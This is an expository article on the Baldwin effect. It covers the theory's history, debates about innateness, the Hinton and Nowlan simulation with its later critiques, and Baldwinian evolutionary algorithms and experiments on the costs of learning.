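# The Baldwin effect and the genetic encoding of learned goals

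## What the Baldwin effect is

The Baldwin effect is the evolutionary process by which something animals first learn becomes, over many generations, part of what they inherit. Learning changes which animals survive and which genes help them, and natural selection spreads those genes. Animals do not pass on what they learn through their genes. The effect is named after the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896, and biologists have disagreed ever since about how often it happens. Most of the literature concerns behaviour, such as birdsong, tool use and speech, but the same reasoning might apply to what an animal wants. That is a harder case, because an animal must usually be able to recognise what it wants.

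### Genes, traits and landscapes

An organism's genotype is its particular set of gene variants. Its phenotype is the body, physiology and behaviour that develop with their help. Development always depends on the environment as well. The English zoologist W. F. R. Weldon made this point to a Belfast audience in 1902 with his student's experiments on water fleas, as Radick recounts in *The Baldwin Effect and the Potentialities for Thoughtful Darwinism around 1900*. The fleas' spines grew shorter as their water became more polluted, but their offspring grew full-length spines if they were born in pure water. Plasticity is this capacity of one genotype to produce different phenotypes. Learning is the kind of plasticity in which the animal's own experience causes the difference in phenotype.

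Natural selection acts on inherited differences. A gene variant associated with more surviving offspring than the alternatives becomes more common. A fitness landscape pictures this process as a map where each point is a possible genotype, similar genotypes are close together, and height represents reproductive success, or fitness. Small mutations move a population a short way across the map, and selection moves it uphill.

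Chastain (2018), in *Information Theory, Developmental Psychology, and the Baldwin Effect*, ranks fitness landscapes by how hard they are to climb. A single hill is easy, because every small step up increases fitness. A flat plain with one peak is harder, because no slope leads to the peak and the population has to drift into it by chance. A rugged landscape is the hardest, because the population must cross a valley to reach a higher peak, and selection pushes it back.

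Many useful behaviours seem to sit on lone peaks. The woodpecker finches of the Galápagos probe for grubs with twigs or cactus spines, and the habit is largely innate. It has several components: finding a tool, sometimes fashioning it, gripping it in the beak, and poking it into the right places. As Papineau points out in *Social Learning and the Baldwin Effect*, none of these is any use without the others. If four separate genes were needed and each occurred independently in one bird in a hundred, only one bird in a hundred million would have all four, and sexual reproduction would soon separate them. Learning offers a way round this, because a bird that inherits some of the components may learn the rest.

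### The two phases

*Sinking In* (Heyes, Chater and Dwyer, 2020) explains the process with an imaginary population of squirrels. Invaders drive the squirrels into an area where the only edible food is a new kind of nut. The nut is nutritious, but its shell opens only after a complicated, repetitive sequence of biting and hammering. Some desperate squirrels are lucky enough to learn the sequence by trial and error, so they can eat and breed. At the end of this first phase, practice has not changed the squirrels' genes, and each young squirrel still has to learn the sequence from scratch.

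In the second phase, genetic differences between squirrels begin to matter. Suppose one squirrel carries a mutation that inclines it to hammer at anything hard after biting it. This was useless in the old forest, but here it saves much of the fumbling, so the squirrel cracks its first nut sooner and on average leaves more young. The mutation spreads, followed by another that improves the grip, and so on, until squirrels crack the nut with very little practice. According to Heyes and her co-authors, the disadvantages of learning must not be too great, the nuts must really improve fitness, and the new situation must last long enough for selection to act. Even then, the behaviour may become only partly inherited.

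One objection is that learning seems irrelevant here, because once the nut is the only food, a gene for cracking it is useful whether or not any squirrel has ever learned to crack one. The philosopher John Watkins argued along these lines that the effect is impossible, adding that animals that survive by learning are no likelier than others to carry the relevant genes. Papineau replies that the hammering mutation helps a squirrel only if it can learn the rest of the sequence. A squirrel that hammered by instinct but could learn nothing would starve along with the others. Without learning, the genes would be useless until they all occurred together. This reply seems right for traits that depend on several factors, each useless alone, but it does little to answer the objection for a trait that a single mutation could supply.

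### Baldwin in 1896, Simpson in 1953

Baldwin's own argument, in *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896), was somewhat different because it stressed survival. He argued that individuals adjust to new conditions during their lifetimes, through physical changes, nervous activity or intelligence, and that these adjustments keep them alive when their inherited traits alone would not. This gives the species time for the missing inherited variations to appear. Baldwin called the process "organic selection". As an example, he imagined creatures that held things with thumb and fingers on the same side, then discovered under stress how to set the thumb against the fingers. If the young could learn the new grip by intelligence or imitation, the species could survive for as long as it took an instinct to replace the learning.

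The palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn and the comparative psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published much the same idea that year. In a later essay, quoted by Radick, Morgan called acquired changes the "foster-parents or nurses" of inherited variations, rather than their parents.

The argument that learning keeps a population alive long enough for genes to catch up has not held up well. Papineau, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, doubts that many environmental changes fit it. An asteroid strike or the felling of a forest is too deadly for a newly learned behavior to help. Slow climate change seldom threatens the whole population, so selection can act without a learning stage. The stronger modern argument is that genes for part of a behavior help an individual that can learn the rest.

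Baldwin also wrote at length about what he called social heredity. Young animals learn by imitation and instruction to do what their parents do, so habits pass between generations without being biologically inherited. Baldwin called this heredity partly because it affects biological heredity, by keeping some animals alive and so influencing which inherited variations survive. He supposed that in most animals social transmission mainly gives instincts time to form, but that in humans the reverse happens, and instincts break up to leave room for learning. Griffiths, in *Beyond the Baldwin Effect*, argues that social heredity was Baldwin's real interest. He also shows that in Baldwin's 1895 book "organic selection" meant the way an individual retains the successful movements out of the many it tries. On Griffiths's reading, Baldwin changed the definition to strengthen his claim to priority over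 Morgan and Osborn.

In a review of *A New Factor in Evolution* at the time, Cattell objected that if the capacity to adjust is itself an inborn variation, then chance variation and natural selection still explain everything, and there is no new factor. Present-day defenders can accept this, because their claim is that ordinary selection has different results when the animals under selection can learn.

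The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson gave the effect its present name in a 1953 essay, which Radick quotes. Simpson described three steps, which may partly overlap. First, individuals respond to their environment with useful changes that are not hereditary. Second, genetic factors with similar effects occur in the population. Third, selection spreads those factors, and the adaptation becomes hereditary. Most later writers mean this version, although Chastain complains that it lost the developmental psychology in Baldwin's work. Simpson thought the process was possible but not very important to evolutionary theory. The evidence is still inconclusive, and Heyes and colleagues, who favour the idea, call it "a promising hypothesis rather than an empirical effect".

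### Four processes that resemble it

The oldest misunderstanding of the Baldwin effect is to confuse it with Lamarckian inheritance, in which a squirrel's practice would itself improve the hereditary material it passes on. The German zoologist August Weismann persuaded Baldwin's generation that changes in the body do not reach the germ cells, and the Baldwin effect does not require them to. If every squirrel were fed equally well, so that skill at cracking nuts no longer affected survival or breeding, the Baldwin effect would stop, whereas Lamarckian improvement would continue as long as the squirrels practised.

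The term "genetic assimilation" comes from the biologist C. H. Waddington, who bred fruit flies until a wing abnormality that had required a heat shock appeared without one. Here it means the step in which a trait stops needing its trigger, whether that trigger was heat or learning. The Baldwin effect is the longer sequence that begins with learning or some other plastic response. Heyes and colleagues note that some biologists reserve "genetic assimilation" for cases in which a changed environment exposes existing genetic variation to selection, with no learning involved.

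Niche construction, which is broader still, happens whenever a population's activities alter the selection acting on its own genes. Dairy farming, for example, led to the inherited ability of some human adults to digest milk. Papineau does not count this as a Baldwin effect, because the inherited trait (digesting lactose) differs from the learned one (keeping cattle). The two processes overlap when animals learn from each other. A gene that disposes young finches to grab twigs is of little use if no bird could work out the rest of the skill alone, but it becomes valuable once there are adults to copy. The learned habit then creates the selection for its own inheritance. Griffiths thinks niche construction and non-genetic inheritance are the bigger subjects, and that biologists have paid the Baldwin effect too much attention.

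The last of the four is selection for general learning ability, which can make behavior less instinctive rather than more. The anatomist Edwin Ray Lankester argued around 1900 that larger brains gave mammals more "educability", so over time learning displaced instinct. A gene that helped squirrels learn everything faster would fit his account, while one that made only nut-cracking easier would fit Baldwin's.

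Real cases can be hard to classify. Heyes and colleagues describe an experiment in which female fruit flies met one fruit flavour with bitter quinine and another without it. The experimenters raised each new generation only from eggs laid on the safe flavour. After 45 generations, the flies learned to link flavours with quinine faster than before, even with tomato and apple, which had not been used in the selection. Control lines without quinine showed no such change. Heyes and colleagues call this a Baldwin effect, but it is a borderline case, because the flies still had to learn which flavour to avoid and had inherited only a faster way of learning it. A companion experiment makes a purely general improvement in learning less likely. After 40 generations in which colour reliably predicted quinine and flavour did not, the flies learned about colour but not flavour. The result was reversed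 when flavour had been the reliable cue.

### Innate, more or less

People may call a trait innate because it is present at birth, universal in the species, a product of natural selection, or insensitive to the environment in which the animal grows up. Papineau observes that real traits can have some of these properties without the others, and he defines innateness by the last one. A trait's norm of reaction is the curve that shows how the trait varies across the environments in which an animal might develop. A trait is more innate when this curve is flatter. No curve is perfectly flat, so innateness is a matter of degree, and a Baldwin effect requires only that the curve become flatter.

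He describes genes as leaving a gap between what an animal senses and what it does, which learning closes. Selection can narrow the gap, but there is little to gain from narrowing it further once almost any normal upbringing will close what remains. This fits well with the woodpecker finches, whose tool use is highly innate but still needs a little trial and error during a short critical period in youth.

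Some critics would rather drop the word "innate" because it suggests a trait that simply unfolds from the genes, and so hides the development that produces it. The comparative psychologist Daniel Lehrman made this argument in 1953 about the pecking of newly hatched chicks. Following the work of Zing-Yang Kuo, he traced the pecking back to head movements that the heartbeat forces on the embryo. Shea (2012), in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, mentions human skin, whose normal structure depends on vitamin C in the diet. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz answered such objections by arguing that the environment may provide necessary support, but the information that makes an innate trait fit its circumstances comes from the genes.

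Shea thinks Lorenz was partly right. In one Caribbean hummingbird, the females grow long curved bills that match the flowers of one plant, while the males grow short straight bills that match another. The bills grow without any contact with the flowers, and they match because selection favoured genetic variants that happened to produce the right shape. But Shea finds the choice between genes and individual learning too narrow for human psychology, since people also depend on information accumulated by their culture that no individual could gather alone. He proposes to replace innateness with "inherited representation", which covers information that selection has built into genes or other channels of inheritance, including culture. On this view, the useful question is where the information behind a well-fitted trait came from.

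His question applies to the squirrels. The first squirrels to crack nuts learned about the shell through their own trials, while their remote descendants get part of that information from selection among their ancestors. This account doesn't require the descendants to develop without experience, so "innate" can still be used comparatively, for a trait that develops reliably without the learning it once required.

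### Behaviour, goal and pointer

The squirrels' biting and hammering is a behaviour, meaning a pattern of movement that certain circumstances set off. Genes might instead have come to encode a goal, meaning an internal standard by which an animal ranks outcomes and from which it learns or plans what to do. For example, a squirrel could inherit a strong liking for the taste of the kernel but no idea of how to reach it. It would still have to discover the biting and hammering for itself, though the liking would keep it trying. Baldwin's account of learning already relied on something similar. In his account, an animal makes many movements, and pleasure and pain determine which of them it keeps, so some outcomes must please or hurt before the learning can begin.

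A goal in this sense can be as simple as an inherited difference in how appealing two outcomes are, since that difference already ranks them. Morgan saw no need to suppose that a hen bird choosing between two displaying males measures them against an ideal. In the passage that Radick reproduces, it is enough that one male arouses a stronger emotion and appetite in her than the other.

An animal can detect a taste from birth, but many other things it would benefit from wanting are harder for genes to specify. Suppose squirrels thrive by feeding in the trees their elders have found to be good, and these trees look different in every valley. No gene could contain a description of the trees that worked everywhere. But a gene might make a young squirrel interested in any place where adults are eating, so that it learns what the local trees look like and comes to value them. This would be a pointer,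 an inherited mechanism that ties reward, attention or emotion to something whose full representation the animal must learn.

The three kinds of squirrel might behave alike in their home valley but differently in a valley where another tree bears a nut with the same kernel inside a shell that has to be twisted open. Inherited hammering would not open the new nut. Squirrels that inherited a liking for the kernel would still want it, and so would learn to twist the shell. Young squirrels that inherited an interest in adults that are feeding would follow them to the new tree before tasting anything. Quicker nut-cracking from one generation to the next would therefore not show what the squirrels had inherited. The quinine experiment has a similar gap. Heyes and colleagues point out that it cannot show whether the selected flies tasted quinine more keenly, paid closer attention to the cues, or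 formed the association in a new way.

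## How learning guides evolution: the Hinton and Nowlan model

Biologists had discussed the Baldwin effect for ninety years when two computer scientists, Hinton and Nowlan (1987), measured its size with a short computer simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. As far as they knew, nobody had done so before. They chose an extreme case because it made the calculations clear, though they admitted it was unrealistic. The case resembles the woodpecker finch's problem, but with twenty components instead of four.

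### Twenty genes and a thousand guesses

Each simulated organism has a small neural network with 20 possible connections. Only one arrangement of connections benefits the organism, and all the others are equally useless. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three versions, or alleles. Allele 1 includes the connection, allele 0 leaves it out, and allele "?" installs a switch that the organism can open or close as it learns. Later accounts simplify the model by assuming that the good network has all 20 connections, so 1 is always correct, 0 is always wrong and ? is undecided.

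The program starts with 1,000 organisms and picks each of their genes at random, with a probability of 0.25 for 1, 0.25 for 0 and 0.5 for ?. Every organism then has up to 1,000 guesses. At each guess it sets all its switches at random, and if this completes the good network, it keeps the settings and stops. Its fitness is 1 + 19n/1000, where n is the number of guesses it has left. Fitness therefore ranges from 1 for an organism that never succeeds to nearly 20 for one that succeeds almost at once.

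The program produces the next generation through 1,000 matings, choosing parents with probability proportional to their fitness. Each mating yields one offspring, which copies its genes from one parent up to a random point in the sequence and from the other parent after that. A successful learner passes on its ?s unchanged, so its offspring have to guess again. There is no mutation, so the population can only reshuffle the alleles it began with.

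The model assumes that an organism can recognise the good network when it finds it, and so knows when to stop guessing. Hinton and Nowlan point out in a footnote that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can begin, and they suggest that some traits now specified by genes "were once behavioral goals of the organism's ancestors". In the simulation, the standard of success is the same for every organism and never evolves. The model can therefore show how genes come to specify the means of reaching a goal, but not how the goal itself became inherited. Showing that required later simulations in which goals could evolve.

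### How learning turns a spike into a slope

Twenty connections with two possible states each give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible networks. Without learning, an organism with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none, so the fitness landscape is flat except for a single peak. If 0 and 1 were equally common and there were no ?s, a population of 1,000 would produce the correct genotype by chance about once in 1,000 generations. When Hinton and Nowlan ran the simulation without learning, it never solved the problem.

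Learning helps only the organisms that carry no 0s, because a single wrong connection makes every guess fail. The chance that all 20 genes avoid 0 is 0.75²⁰, or 0.0032, so about 3 of the 1,000 founders have none. Among genes that are not 0, ?s are twice as common as 1s, so a typical founder without 0s has about 13 undecided genes. With 1,000 guesses at 8,192 possible combinations, it has an 11 per cent chance of success. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, calculated that no founder succeeds 57 per cent of the time.

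In Harvey's runs, organisms that succeeded early in life typically emerged between the fifth and fifteenth generations. Their fitness could be nearly 20 times that of the others, and their genes spread very fast. From then on, selection can improve the population gradually, because replacing a ? with a 1 halves the number of combinations an organism has left to try, so it usually succeeds sooner. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close.

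The model learns by random guessing, which is deliberately crude. Guessing is reasonable when all wrong answers are equally bad, but most real tasks give some sign of improvement along the way. Hinton and Nowlan expected that a better learning method would strengthen their case. They also thought that genes did not need to control one connection each, because genes that merely shifted the odds for many connections would still benefit from the search.

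### Why the last few genes stay undecided

The strength of selection at each stage follows from the fitness formula. Suppose an organism has k undecided genes and all its other genes are correct. Each guess succeeds with probability p = 2⁻ᵏ. The organism guesses again only if all its earlier guesses have failed, up to a limit of 1,000, so the expected number of guesses is 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + ... + (1 − p)⁹⁹⁹ = (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰)/p. Each guess lowers fitness by 0.019, so the expected fitness is 20 − 0.019(1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰)/p.

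| Undecided genes (k) | Chance of success within 1,000 guesses | Expected guesses | Expected fitness | Gain from making one more gene correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11% | 941 | 2.1 | 49% |
| 10 | 62% | 639 | 7.9 | 48% |
| 9 | 86% | 440 | 11.6 | 31% |
| 5 | almost certain | 32 | 19.39 | 1.6% |
| 3 | almost certain | 8 | 19.85 | 0.4% |
| 1 | almost certain | 2 | 19.96 | 0.1% |
| 0 | certain | 1 | 19.98 | none |

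An organism with nine undecided genes can expect nearly 50 per cent more offspring than one with ten. Going from one undecided gene to none saves only one guess on average and raises fitness by about 0.1 per cent. (Harvey treats an organism born with the whole network as needing no guesses, which doubles the gain to 0.2 per cent.) In a population of 1,000, genetic drift, which arises from chance differences in which organisms breed, can easily outweigh such a small advantage.

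Hinton and Nowlan noticed the weak selection on the last few genes in their own results. The 0s disappeared within about 20 generations, while the ?s declined slowly and seemed to level off at about 45 per cent of all genes. When Harvey repeated the simulation 20 times for 500 generations, the ?s fell to between 6 and 20 per cent, with an average of about 11 per cent, or two genes in twenty. In 19 of the 20 runs, however, at least one gene had become ? in every organism. Once that happens, there are no 1s left at that position for selection to favour, and without mutation the gene stays ? permanently.

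Weak selection only partly explains why some genes remain ?s. Harvey's rule of thumb is that drift overrides selection when twice the population size multiplied by the selective advantage is about 1 or less. He calculates a value of 3.8 for the last undecided gene and about 15 when four genes are undecided, yet one of his runs ended with four genes stuck at ?. He attributes this discrepancy to hitch-hiking. Within ten generations of the first success, at least half of all the genes in the population typically come from the organism that achieved it. Its ?s spread along with its correct genes, and the 1s at those positions may be nearly gone before selection can act on them.

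The figure of 45 per cent is harder to accept. It would mean nine undecided genes per organism, and making one more of these correct would still raise expected fitness by 31 per cent. Selection that strong should not stall unless the population has already lost the correct alleles at many positions, and in Harvey's runs it had not. Harvey could not account for the figure. He suggested that it came from a quirk in the original program, or that the hand-drawn graph was only meant as a rough guide. It seems safer to conclude that a few genes usually stay undecided, rather than nearly half.

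### Selection for learning or for an innate trait?

Because the ?s persisted, Fontanari and Santos (2017) argue in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* that the original simulation and its many repetitions showed only that selection favours the ability to learn, which is hardly surprising. In their view, evidence for the Baldwin effect would require the ?s to disappear as well as the 0s.

The numbers only partly support this. If selection had removed the 0s and favoured neither of the other alleles, the population would have kept its original ratio of two ?s to every 1, and about 67 per cent of its genes would have been undecided. Hinton and Nowlan's graph shows 45 per cent, and Harvey's runs averaged 11 per cent. A typical early individual with no 0s and 13 undecided genes would probably die without finding the good network, whereas a descendant with two undecided genes needs four guesses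 on average. If innateness is a matter of degree, this is an incomplete Baldwin effect. Fontanari and Santos are right that the short runs did not show the trait becoming fully innate.

They then carried out the missing test. Using the original settings, they ran the simulation a very large number of times, each time until the whole population carried the correct genotype or could no longer reach it. The population became fully innate in 16.7 per cent of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. In the other runs, at least one gene had settled on ? or 0. They estimate that without learning, the chance of full success is about 9 in 100 million. The event is too rare to count, so they got this figure by extending a fitted curve, but learning would still have an enormous advantage even if the estimate were far off. The paper criticises Hinton and Nowlan's evidence, but its own results support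 their conclusion more strongly.

Fontanari and Santos also found that, with 20 genes, full encoding was most likely when organisms had roughly 250 guesses rather than 1,000. Because fitness depends on the fraction of guesses left, each guess lowers fitness by more when the allowance is smaller, which strengthens selection on the last few genes. If the allowance is too small, though, hardly any organism learns anything. When they made the allowance itself heritable, selection favoured organisms with large allowances, although a moderate one would have made the population more likely to reach full encoding.

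In an earlier paper, *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) make a different criticism. They argue that the population could have found the correct genotype without learning. When they removed the learnable ? alleles, made 0 and 1 equally common, and kept the population at 1,000, the correct genotype took over in 17.2 per cent of runs. With a population of about 10,000, it took over in almost every run.

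This contradicts Hinton and Nowlan's claim that without learning, mating would break up the correct genotype faster than it could spread. They had reasoned that a correct organism would leave fewer than one correct offspring on average. Santos and colleagues calculated that it would leave about two. Each offspring of a correct organism takes a stretch of genes from its other parent, and is correct only if that stretch is all 1s. When half of all genes are 1s, the chance of this is 1/2ⁱ for a stretch of i genes, or about 1 in 19 when averaged over the 19 places where the two parents' genes can join. But a correct organism has 20 times the usual fitness, so it takes part in about 40 matings, which gives the average of about two. Those offspring also leave about two correct offspring each, so the genotype spreads.

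The similarity between 17.2 and 16.7 per cent does not show that learning made no difference, because Santos and colleagues started with half of all genes correct, whereas the original simulation started with only a quarter. With a quarter correct, their calculation gives a 1 in 57 chance of a correct offspring instead of 1 in 19, and 40 matings produce only about 0.7 correct offspring. Hinton and Nowlan's claim therefore holds for the gene frequencies they used with learning, and fails when half the genes are correct. The correct genotype would also be far harder to find in the first place, because the chance of all 20 genes being correct is 0.25²⁰, or about one in a trillion. Santos and colleagues show that in an infinite asexual population the correct genotype would take over within 15 generations even from that starting point, but an infinite population contains it from the beginning.

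The benefit of learning depends heavily on the starting conditions. Fontanari and Santos report that when correct genes are already common and ?s are rare, learning lowers the chance that the correct genotype takes over. The number of guesses also happened to suit the problem. Founders had ten ?s on average, which gives 1,024 combinations, close to the 1,000 guesses they were allowed. With 30 genes and the same 1,000 guesses, Santos and colleagues calculate that even an arbitrarily large population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations.

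Hinton and Nowlan also claimed that one learning trial could be almost as helpful to evolution as producing and testing a new organism. Santos and colleagues estimated a smaller benefit, with about ten trials equivalent to one organism. Learning would still save time if a trial takes a moment and an organism takes a lifetime to grow and test.

Neither side shows how often evolution faces problems like this. Hinton and Nowlan accepted that their effect matters only where the landscape would be hard to climb without learning, and that biologists who expect gentle slopes everywhere have little reason to care about it. Fontanari and Santos doubt that nature contains any structures that are useless until complete. The simulation shows that the process can work and how large the effect is under stated conditions, but it provides no evidence that any actual instinct arose this way.

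### Cooperation in place of learning

Learning helps in the model because it gives value to an incomplete set of genes, and other things could do the same. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) replaces the guessing with cooperation between organisms that each have only some of the genes. Every gene in this version is a 1 or a 0, with no ?s. The program sorts 1,024 organisms into groups of four, and a group succeeds if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member has a 1. The program reshuffles the members of failed groups into new groups, for up to 20 rounds. Members of groups that succeed early are up to 20 times as likely to become parents as organisms that never succeed.

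At the start, each gene has a 30 per cent chance of being 1, so an organism has six correct genes on average. Its chance of having all 20 is about 1 in 30 billion. The four members of a group have about a 1 in 240 chance of having all 20 between them, so roughly one of the 256 groups succeeds in the first round. The average number of correct genes then rose quickly to 16 and more slowly towards 20. Without cooperation, the population did not find the complete set.

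Progress slows near the end for the same reason that the ?s persist. When organisms have 16 correct genes on average, a random group of four succeeds 97 per cent of the time, so a seventeenth adds little. When Houghton gave an extra advantage to any organism that had the complete set by itself, the average rose rapidly to 20. Cooperation can therefore start the increase, but individuals will inherit the whole trait only if something also favours those that are self-sufficient.

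Houghton calls the simulation a demonstration rather than a proof. It requires that animals can pool their partial abilities. In a later paper, he gives the example of two jungle fowl. One has a gene for recognising snakes but cannot scare them off, while the other has a gene for standing tall at snakes but seldom notices them. Neither gene is much use alone, but both are worth having if the first bird squawks and the second responds. Such pooling could help with behaviour but not with an eye, because animals cannot combine fragments of one.

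*Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (Houghton, 2025) tests the idea on a more rugged landscape. The "organisms" are rules for updating a row of three-state cells. A rule's fitness is the number of updates before every cell goes blank, and a rule that never stops counts as a failure. A small change to a rule can improve it slightly or ruin it. At each step, the program removes the worst of 25 groups of four rules and replaces it with offspring of the best group. In one version, a group's score is the sum of its members' fitness, and in the cooperative version it is the fitness of its best member.

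After 5,000 steps, the fittest rule in a typical cooperative population lasted 149 updates, compared with 48.5 in the version without cooperation. The cooperative populations also stayed more varied. In one typical run without cooperation, 97 of the 100 rules ended with the same fitness, compared with 29 in a cooperative run. Weak rules survived alongside a strong one, and some of their descendants later did better. This supports the view that sheltering imperfect variants can help evolution search. However, this model is further from the Baldwin effect than the 2024 model, because no shared or learned ability gradually becomes one that each individual inherits.

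### Baldwinian algorithms

Programmers who use simulated evolution to solve practical problems have also borrowed the idea. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a set of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of them, and discards the worst. Many such algorithms add local search, which improves a candidate by small steps until no single step helps. This corresponds to learning within a lifetime. *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) compares three ways of using local search, each named after a biological theory.

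A Darwinian algorithm scores each new candidate without local search. A Lamarckian algorithm improves the candidate by local search and keeps the improved version, so the candidate's offspring inherit whatever it "learned". A Baldwinian algorithm scores the candidate by how good it becomes after local search, but keeps the original version. The Lamarckian method is easy in software because the solution and the "genes" are the same string of symbols. In an animal, as Hinton and Nowlan point out, something would have to work backwards from a changed brain to the genetic changes that would produce it, which is a very hard calculation even if the desired changes are known.

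Benito and colleagues tested the algorithms on two standard problems about networks of points joined by lines. In the first, the program must find as many points as possible with no two directly joined. On one set of large random networks, the Darwinian algorithm found an average of 30.7 points, the Lamarckian 37.8 and the Baldwinian 42.1, while a specialised program found 45.6. In the second, the program must divide the points into two groups with as many lines as possible running between them. The Lamarckian and Baldwinian algorithms performed almost equally well on this problem, and both usually beat the Darwinian one.

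These results somewhat overstate the benefit of local search. Each algorithm could score 40,000 candidates, but the work done by local search did not count towards that limit, and the Baldwinian algorithm took the longest to run. In the first problem, the local search was a repair step that removed points until no two were joined. The Darwinian algorithm did worse partly because it had to find valid solutions without this step.

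Their mathematical result shows more clearly why the Baldwinian method can win. It concerns a deliberately misleading problem called DeceptiveLeadingBlocks, whose solution is a long string of 1s divided into blocks. Each completed block earns points, counting from the left. The first incomplete block also earns a few points, with more points for more 0s. In blocks of four, for example, 0000 scores 3, 0001 scores 2, 0011 scores 1 and 0111 scores nothing, but 1111 scores 4 and lets the program move on to the next block. Every small improvement leads away from the answer, so the program gets stuck at 0000.

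The algorithms in the proof keep one candidate at a time, make one altered copy, and accept the copy if it scores at least as well. The Darwinian algorithm can escape from 0000 only by changing all four digits in one step, because every intermediate block scores less. The Lamarckian algorithm needs to change three digits at once, and local search then changes the fourth. If it changes only one or two, local search returns the block to 0000.

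The Baldwinian algorithm also gives 0001 and 0011 the same score as 0000, since local search would turn all of them into 0000. But it keeps the unimproved block, so it can move between them without lowering its score. Eventually it reaches 0111, which local search turns into 1111, and the score jumps.

For a string of length L and blocks of fixed length b, the expected number of steps grows as Lᵇ⁺¹ for the Darwinian algorithm, Lᵇ for the Lamarckian and L² for the Baldwinian (L⁵, L⁴ and L² for blocks of four). The Baldwinian advantage shrinks when the work of local search is counted. If every step of local search requires scoring all L neighbouring strings, the Baldwinian algorithm needs about L⁴ scorings, while the other two need at most about Lᵇ⁺¹. The Baldwinian algorithm is then slower for blocks of two, level for blocks of three, and faster for blocks of four or more. Benito and colleagues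 note that a local search needing fewer scorings would help the Lamarckian algorithm too, but by no more than a factor of L, so the Baldwinian algorithm would still be faster for blocks of five or more. This fits an older belief among programmers that Baldwinian search suits harder problems.

Learning can speed up the search for a solution without making the solution innate. The proof measures the time until local search produces the complete string of 1s, even if the stored string is still incomplete, as it usually is. A block scores the same whether it has all its 1s or is missing one that local search can supply, so the algorithm has no strong tendency to fill the gap. Benito and colleagues show that in a long string a constant fraction of the finished blocks can be expected to have one digit missing, which local search must supply again every time the program scores the candidate. In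 Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, by contrast, every guess reduces an organism's fitness, which favours a 1 over a ?. Without that penalty, the population would still have gained from learning, but there would have been little selection for replacing the learning with genes.

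## When a learned trait becomes innate and when it stays learned

Whether genes take over a learned trait depends on four conditions: learning must carry some disadvantage, small genetic changes must be able to supply part of the trait, the trait must stay useful for long enough, and the population must contain heritable differences that selection can act on. Even when all four hold, learning that works very well can slow the process. Biologists have tested parts of this account on animals, mostly fruit flies, and the results are less clear-cut than those from simulations.

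### What learning costs

Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, makes the cost of learning one of two requirements for genetic assimilation. If learning took no time or energy and never failed, a squirrel that had to learn to crack nuts would leave as many young as one born with the skill, and selection would favour neither.

Many of the computer scientists who followed Hinton and Nowlan wrote only about the benefits of learning. To correct this, Turney's *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* lists ten trade-offs between learning and instinct. Experimenting can be dangerous, for example when an animal has to learn about snakes by trial and error. It also takes energy, and an animal is vulnerable until it has finished learning, especially if it is learning to defend itself. Learning is less reliable than instinct because an animal may never have the right experience. Learning also serves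 an animal's immediate goals, such as eating food that tastes good, and pursuing them may not leave it the most offspring.

Learning also has advantages. It can adjust when circumstances change, which instinct usually cannot, and it can use more detailed feedback. In a task with ten possible answers, selection can only remove individuals that answer wrongly, whereas a teacher can tell a pupil which answer was right. Turney concludes that the best balance shifts over time, favouring learning while a behaviour is new and instinct later, if a suitable instinct can evolve.

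Versace (2015), in *Experimental evolution, behavior and genetics*, reviews experiments in which fruit flies bred for better learning had less competitive larvae and shorter lives. These disadvantages come from having the ability, whether or not a fly uses it. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, looked for a separate harm from using it, by comparing flies that repeatedly had to learn with flies of the same genotype that did not. The difference matters for the Baldwin effect because a gene that makes one behaviour innate spares the animal from learning that behaviour, but leaves it with its general ability to learn and the disadvantages of having that ability. Harm from using the ability therefore favours the assimilation of a particular behaviour, while harm from having it mainly favours animals that learn less well in general.

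### Small steps, a steady target and enough variation

Mayley calls his other requirement neighbourhood correlation, which means that animals that differ only slightly in their traits must also differ only slightly in their genes. Suppose a young squirrel learns a skill during its lifetime. For the skill to become innate, some mutations must cause a squirrel to be born with a small part of it, so that it has less to learn. If the nearest genotype that supplied any part of the skill differed from the squirrel's own in hundreds of places, selection could not reach it, however valuable the skill was.

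Hinton and Nowlan built this correlation into their model by giving each connection its own gene, so a single gene could supply any correct setting that a learner found. Real genes affect behaviour through the growth of a brain. Downing argues in *Development and the Baldwin Effect* that development complicates the relationship between genes and behaviour so much that the correlation exists in nature only at a very coarse level. If he is right, some learned traits should become innate more easily than others. A mutation might well make squirrels readier to gnaw or fonder of a taste, since both traits vary by degree. It is harder to imagine a mutation that supplies the fourth step of a hammering sequence without changing the other steps.

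The learned trait must also stay useful long enough for selection to make it innate. Suppose flies can lay their eggs on oranges or pineapples, and only one of these is safe in any generation. Oranges are safe in a fraction *f* of generations, and a fly's early experience directs it to the safe fruit with probability *r*. An inherited preference for oranges succeeds in a fraction *f* of generations, and a learner succeeds with probability *r*, minus any disadvantage from learning itself. If *f* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.8, the inherited preference does better. If *f* is 0.5 and *r* is unchanged, it does worse, and selection favors learning. These averages overstate how well the inherited preference does over many generations, because all the flies that have it fail together when oranges are unsafe.

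The biologist Aimee Dunlap tested this idea in her doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009). Over 30 generations of flies, she varied both how reliable the flies' experience was and how fixed the best action was. As she had predicted, the combination determined whether learning or non-learning evolved. The result is harder to apply outside the laboratory. In *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) warn that definitions of environmental change differ markedly between models, and that researchers often struggle to measure the relevant kind.

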